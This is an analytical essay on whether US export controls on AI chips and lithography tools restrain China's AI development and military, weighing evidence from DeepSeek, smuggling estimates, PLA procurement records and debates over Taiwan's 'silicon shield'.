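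Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, argue in War on the Rocks that having an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine would not enable China to reproduce it. A laser hits about 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce the light, and the mirrors are so smooth that one the size of Germany would have bumps of only a tenth of a millimeter. But they think getting the parts to work together is the harder problem. The laser gives off heat and the holder for the chip pattern vibrates as it accelerates, but neither the heat nor the vibration can be allowed to disturb the rest of the machine, which has to run for months.

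ASML developed its lithography machine with about 5,000 suppliers over decades of tests and failures. The machine has over 100,000 components, or roughly 700,000 counting the parts inside them. The engineers learned much of what they know by doing and never wrote it down, and no one person knows all of it. A stolen blueprint or a recruited engineer might therefore speed up work on one component without showing how to build the whole machine.

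A working copy would also need suitable photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical in which the pattern forms. It has to suit the machine's exact dose of light and must not give off vapors that dirty the mirrors. A few mostly Japanese companies make nearly all of the approved supply. Tokyo Electron sells essentially all the equipment for applying and developing photoresist, and Lasertec, another Japanese company, has a near-monopoly on tools that inspect the pattern masks with EUV light. China would have to develop substitutes that work with one another and with the machine.

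ASML has about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' fabs to keep its machines running, and each trains for almost a year before working alone. One reportedly predicted a breakdown by feeling a slight warp in a cooling hose.

The authors' best evidence is that China has not yet matched the immersion DUV machines of the late 2000s. Its toolmakers apparently planned to deliver only five of their own in 2026. The argument is convincing for the next few years, but the authors rule out copying only within a "policy-relevant timeframe", which they never define. CNAS, which doubts Chinese claims in this field, says the prototype won't be commercially viable until 2030 at the earliest, which is not very far away.

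In the meantime, China can make AI chips without EUV. CNAS considers this the greater danger because China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and to power them it is adding new energy sources about ten times as fast as the United States. DUV machines need maintenance from ASML, about every six months according to an expert CNAS cites. CNAS thinks a servicing ban would seriously degrade China's DUV machines within a year.

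Gilli and colleagues also point to a way around ASML's lead. Chinese researchers are working on other sources of EUV light, including particle accelerators and a technique called steady-state microbunching, which a group at Tsinghua University is moving out of the laboratory. These would replace the tin droplets that ASML and its light-source company Cymer spent years perfecting. Gilli and colleagues say that none is close to ready, but that each "resets the experience curve" on which ASML's lead depends. The reset would be partial, since a new light source still needs suitable mirrors, masks and photoresist.

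Huawei is trying another route, stacking layers of circuits. It aims for 295 million transistors per square millimeter by 2031. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that an AMD chip due in 2026 has about 460 million, counted the same way.

### DeepSeek as disputed evidence

The controls could hold back Chinese chips without holding back Chinese AI. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million. The next month it released a reasoning model, R1, at very low prices, and technology shares fell. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to use compute more efficiently. A week later, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argued that the United States needed to improve its controls rather than reduce them.

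What DeepSeek's success shows about the controls depends largely on which chips it had. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says that the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had modified to escape the 2022 limits, made DeepSeek's rise possible. Its success is therefore little evidence of what happens to a developer that can't get good chips, but it does show that officials set the 2022 limits badly.

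In testimony to Congress, Allen found some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI. But he rejected the idea that advanced AI no longer needs huge numbers of leading chips. American companies can also adopt more efficient methods, and they have far more chips to run them on.

The shortage seems to hurt most after training, when a company has to run its model for millions of users. The Asia Society notes that DeepSeek's service often slows down. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, capped new daily registrations for its coding product at 20 percent of their earlier level because demand had overwhelmed its servers.

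### Smuggling and total compute

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. Its 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted that figure for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which gave about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the likely number of gray-market sellers in China, where reselling these chips is legal, by the likely sales of each. Scaling the result up for chips that bypass such sellers gave about 700,000. The detection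 rate in the first estimate is largely a guess, based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected. Two unproven cases also account for almost 90 percent of the reported chips. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Super Micro diverted $2.5 billion worth of chips. In the other, chips imported by the Singapore company Megaspeed seem to be missing from its data centers.

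Chinese companies had another illicit source of chips. RAND estimates that TSMC unlawfully made chips for China equal to about a million H100s, though the technology was about four years old. In 2025 RAND thought this far exceeded all smuggling, but Epoch AI's later figures suggest the two amounts were similar.

Smuggling on this scale shows that chips are getting past the controls. Feith also takes it as a sign that the controls are "biting", since nobody pays smugglers for something they can easily buy. Both can be true, but if Epoch AI is right, enforcing the existing rules would have cut China's compute by a third.

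China is far behind even with the smuggled chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly 9 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to separate data from Epoch AI.

The gap in new production is much wider. Feith, who wants tighter controls, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. It puts American production in 2026 at the equivalent of about 6.9 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1 to 2 percent as much. Huawei may also speed up. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, another Global Times report, that Huawei now expects its Ascend 960DT chip in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early.

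China lags much less in AI models than in compute. Kyle Chan told a House committee that the best Chinese models trail American ones by "several months or more". He blamed a lack of money as well as the controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap could grow to nine months. In November 2026 Washington moved against smuggling and rented compute, while American AI companies tried to stop distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival model's answers. If Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell how much the export controls contributed, because distillation does not require smuggled or rented chips.

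## What the controls mean for military AI and for Taiwan

The case for the controls assumes that advanced chips would help China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The best public evidence comes from the PLA, which publishes many of its requests to suppliers.

### What the PLA tries to buy

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* analyzes thousands of AI-related requests that PLA units had published over the previous three years. McFaul and Bresnick, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published the article in April 2026 on the website of CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory.

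They found that the PLA wants systems built on commercial Chinese models, including those of DeepSeek, which trained its models on American-designed chips. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system that could translate documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a network for practicing cyber operations, connected to DeepSeek and offering "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

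The PLA also asks for the chips themselves. In May 2025, one of its laboratories requested sixteen Nvidia H100s for electromagnetic and infrared modeling. A year earlier, a unit had tried to rent 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to have Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. These requests suggest that some PLA units are willing to rely on American chips, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them for security reasons.

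But a unit may not have received what it requested, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot estimate how many American chips the PLA uses. Many of the requests also require Chinese technology. In 2020, by contrast, CSET researchers reviewed 21,088 Chinese military contracts and found that every purchase of AI chips specified American products. Gregory Allen cites that review in CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*.

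There is some evidence of actual purchases. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, traced a network of 374 companies through more than 3,800 military and government records. Sellers often hid American chips inside supposedly Chinese servers. Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but didn't stop the PLA. More than 540 of the records name a particular AI chip, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls* describes a cybersecurity unit that wanted A100 servers to run a password-cracking program.

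The documented purchases are small. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) counts at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes, some with hidden military or intelligence ties, bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The chips cost $1.7 million in total, or about $30,000 each. The real total is probably much higher, since buyers have strong reasons to conceal such purchases.

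A ban on AI chips could weaken the PLA even though most weapons run on older chips, which the October 2022 controls don't cover. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that some military AI, such as software that spots targets in images, does not necessarily need advanced chips. But the PLA also wants to train and run language models, combine data from many sensors, improve its cyber operations and give commanders advice during a battle, and this work does need them. Bresnick thinks the PLA may want AI advisers partly because Chinese strategists doubt that its inexperienced officers could keep up in a fast war.

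The Pentagon had a similar experience with Project Maven, which it began in 2017 to speed up its use of AI. The department's ordinary computers proved useless for the job. Allen says the project's budget eventually passed $250 million a year, and a significant share went to specialized computing.

Chip smuggling is so extensive that the controls can't do much to stop a laboratory from getting sixteen chips. Training a leading model takes far more chips, which are harder to hide, and a company that can't get them will probably build a weaker model. The controls therefore affect the PLA mostly through companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. This is a problem for the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, which relies on buyers to screen their customers, because a civilian company can pass every check, train a model and publish it for anyone to download, including the PLA.

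It is less clear how much a weaker model would hurt the PLA. Bresnick notes that many of its requests involve small sums and short deadlines, which suggests the PLA is still finding out what works. For that purpose, a model several months behind the best American one may be good enough.

### Huang's case for selling and Barry's reply

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic disclosed a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A week later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with Huang. For about forty minutes, Patel kept asking what responsibility a company bears if it sells an adversary the compute to train such a model. In the War on the Rocks article *How America Lost Its Most Important Defense Tech Habit*, Barry (2026) criticizes Huang for avoiding the question.

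Huang argued that further chip sales would change little because China already has enough compute for whatever it wants to do. He said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity" and that China had plenty of it. He also argued that leaving the Chinese market would help build a rival technology base. Developers who couldn't buy from Nvidia would turn to Huawei, and Chinese companies would release models built on Huawei's chips for anyone to use. Those models could then become the standard choice in poorer countries. He compared this to the American telecommunications industry, which dominated in the 1990s and lost its position through a series of concessions that each seemed sensible.

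Barry says War on the Rocks has already discussed the case for looser controls at length. Brookings published its own version in *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). If AI far beyond human ability were close, and only the best American chips could produce it, a blockade of a few years might give the United States a permanent advantage. But Brookings thought AI progress had stalled. In that case, the controls mostly keep American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market.

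That was in February 2026. Anthropic disclosed Mythos less than two months later, and AI has not plateaued. By the commentary's reasoning, continued rapid progress is a reason to keep the controls tight. Its other point does not depend on a plateau: Chinese companies have built good models despite the controls, and Zhipu built one entirely on Chinese chips.

Huang's claim that China has enough compute seems inconsistent with Zhipu's limits on new users. According to Feith, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huang's claim also seems to conflict with his other argument, since Nvidia would have little to sell Chinese companies if they had all the compute they wanted.

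The worry that China will build a rival technology base is more serious, but selling it American chips may not prevent that. Beijing has told data centers to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and Bresnick says it is buying American chips while it builds replacements. A writer for Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that DeepSeek trains on American chips but is adapting its software to run on Chinese ones. Brookings' *Ball game's over* goes further, saying Chinese regulators no longer trust American suppliers and wouldn't let companies depend on them again. The H200 deliveries of August 2026 suggest that claim was a little too strong.

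Barry accepts that Huang's arguments aren't "wrong on [their] face". But export controls are only one of many decisions Washington has to make about future chips and which countries get them. An American lead gives Washington time to make those decisions. Barry thinks the government should decide how to use that time, and that it can't do so well unless the people who build the technology tell it what their products can do. Barry calls this the "transmission function".

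Barry wants a task force on AI modeled on the Pentagon task force that J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, led in 1976. Bucy's task force recommended that the United States control militarily critical technologies rather than finished products, and Congress put much of this into the Export Administration Act of 1979. On the new task force, chip and AI executives would meet in public with defense and intelligence officials. It would belong to the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, which the Pentagon created in January 2026 by merging two advisory boards. Allied companies such as ASML and TSMC would take part in a wider version.

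A task force could get executives to commit themselves on the record, but it wouldn't change their incentives. Bucy may not have had to choose between candor and sales, because a rule aimed at know-how lets a manufacturer keep selling its products. Washington wants Nvidia to withhold the products themselves. Barry also credits Bucy's report with shaping two decades of CoCom policy, but that isn't much of a recommendation if CoCom's controls leaked as badly as Lind and Mastanduno argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

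Barry's present-day examples also fit Patel's question only loosely. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and sued when the defense secretary labeled it a "supply chain risk". OpenAI negotiated similar limits into its contract. Barry counts both as examples of the transmission function, but both concern what the American military may do with AI, while Patel was asking about an adversary.

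Barry is a managing partner of Blackbird, a venture firm that invests in defense and dual-use technology, so he has a financial interest in close ties between the Pentagon and the technology industry.

### Whether chips protect Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would endanger TSMC's factories, which make nearly all of the most powerful AI chips. The idea that these factories protect the island is known as the "silicon shield". The original argument, which dates from 2000 or earlier, was that Taiwan's chips, like Kuwait's oil, were so important that the United States would intervene to save them. Later versions also relied on China's need for the chips.

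Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, a War on the Rocks article, argue that American export controls are weakening this protection:

1. China gains little by seizing TSMC if it can't replace the foreign suppliers that TSMC needs. Irreplaceable chokepoints therefore deter an invasion.
2. Broad export controls push China to make its own replacements.
3. The more self-sufficient China becomes, the less it would lose by going to war.
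4. The United States should therefore keep its controls narrow and say what would end them.

Japan could use the oil from the Indonesian fields it seized in the Second World War, but TSMC's factories need foreign machines, chemicals and software. Pham and Scholten say that if TSMC could make everything itself, its factories would be a reason to invade. They prefer the term "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers interlocked their shields.

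Their academic study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), compares international crises to see which combinations of conditions are associated with escalation. It concludes that trade within complex supply chains deters conflict much better than ordinary trade does. This supports the general idea, but chips are only one case in the study, and there has been no war over Taiwan to learn from.

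CFR's *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* objects that such arguments overstate the importance of chips in relations between China and Taiwan, since Beijing wanted the island long before TSMC existed. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, replies that this explains why China might invade but not why it hasn't. He argues that the costs of invading have always outweighed the benefits, and that chips now affect both. In 2022, for instance, a prominent Chinese economist called for China to seize TSMC.

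McKinney still doubts that foreign suppliers are enough of a deterrent, because Chinese engineers might eventually get captured factories working well enough. For this reason, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed in *Broken Nest* that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chipmaking machines if China invaded. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could disable its EUV machines remotely, which would have much the same effect. McKinney warns that China could prevent this by first cutting the fifteen cables that connect Taiwan to the internet.

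All of this assumes that China would want the factories to work. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) describes a case in which it wouldn't. The controls stop China from buying Taiwan's best chips, which the American lead in AI depends on. If Chinese leaders believed this lead was about to become decisive, they would have a reason to cut off the supply, and destroying the factories would do that as well as capturing them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still expect politics to matter more than AI in any decision to attack. But if they are right about the incentive, a kill switch would not remove it.

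### Whether the controls make China self-sufficient

China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls. Allen points out that Beijing announced more than $100 billion in chip subsidies in 2014, and that its 2015 industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, aimed to replace imports in key industries. Bresnick adds that strict controls would now do little to strengthen the drive. China knows Washington could cut it off at any time, so it will keep subsidizing its chip industry even if Washington relaxes the rules.

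The controls could still have sped up China's effort to make its own chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says they have "clearly accelerated" that effort. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes the same case about bans on chip sales.

A ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, but a ban on chipmaking tools limits how many Huawei can serve. Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, therefore asks whether tighter controls on tools, including those for older chips, could keep China dependent on imported chips for longer, though at a significant cost. Pham and Scholten's argument is stronger against chip bans than against tool bans. It also assumes that China can find substitutes fairly soon, but Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the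 Choke*, another War on the Rocks article, argues that American chip controls will outlast China's power over rare earths.

McKinney extends the argument about self-sufficiency. If China suffers most of the loss in peacetime, it has less to lose in a war, but if its efforts to replace foreign chips fail, seizing TSMC may look like the only way to catch up. Both claims are plausible, but together they mean that the controls raise the risk of war whether or not they work, which makes the theory difficult to test.

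### Whether a self-sufficient China is more dangerous

Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. A country that depends heavily on trade and expects to lose it may decide to fight. By that logic, the most dangerous period is when China still needs foreign chips but no longer expects to get them. Self-sufficiency in chips might make war less likely by giving China less reason to fight over them.

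Chips are also only one reason for China not to invade Taiwan. In the ChinaTalk interview *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*, McKinney estimates that China would need to land about half a million soldiers to overcome Taiwan's 169,000. That would be just as hard if China made all its own chips. However, McKinney and his co-author Peter Harris think military deterrence has weakened. Taiwan's air force was superior to China's until 2004, and Taiwan's defense spending fell from over 5 percent of GDP in the mid-1990s to below 2 percent, before recovering slightly. They conclude that peace now depends more on China's restraint, which comes partly from trade and chips.

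Pham and Scholten want to limit controls to technologies with direct military uses, and to add expiry dates and clear conditions for removal. The PLA's requests show why limiting controls to military technologies would be hard. If the PLA uses the same DeepSeek models as everyone else, the chips that trained them have both civilian and military uses. Conditions for removal seem more practical, but Washington has already eased several rules without asking for any restraint over Taiwan, and Beijing has kept replacing American chips.

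Pham and Scholten admit that their conclusion depends on when war is most likely. They assume that the risk is spread fairly evenly over the short and long term. If it is concentrated in the short term, controls that would otherwise be a mistake could be sensible. In an invented example, broad controls halve the risk of war for four years by preserving an American military advantage, then raise it by half for ten years as China becomes self-sufficient. If the risk would otherwise be 2 percent every year, the controls prevent about 4 percentage points of risk and later add about 10. If it would be 4 percent a year for the first four years and 0.5 percent afterwards, they prevent about 8 points and add only 2.5.

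Xi Jinping has ordered the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't expect the United States to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Once it does, China would gain less by cutting off Taiwan's chips, so China has an incentive to act sooner. Pham and Scholten concede that a high near-term risk might justify keeping a technological edge over China. But if Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are right, that edge could give China a reason to attack.
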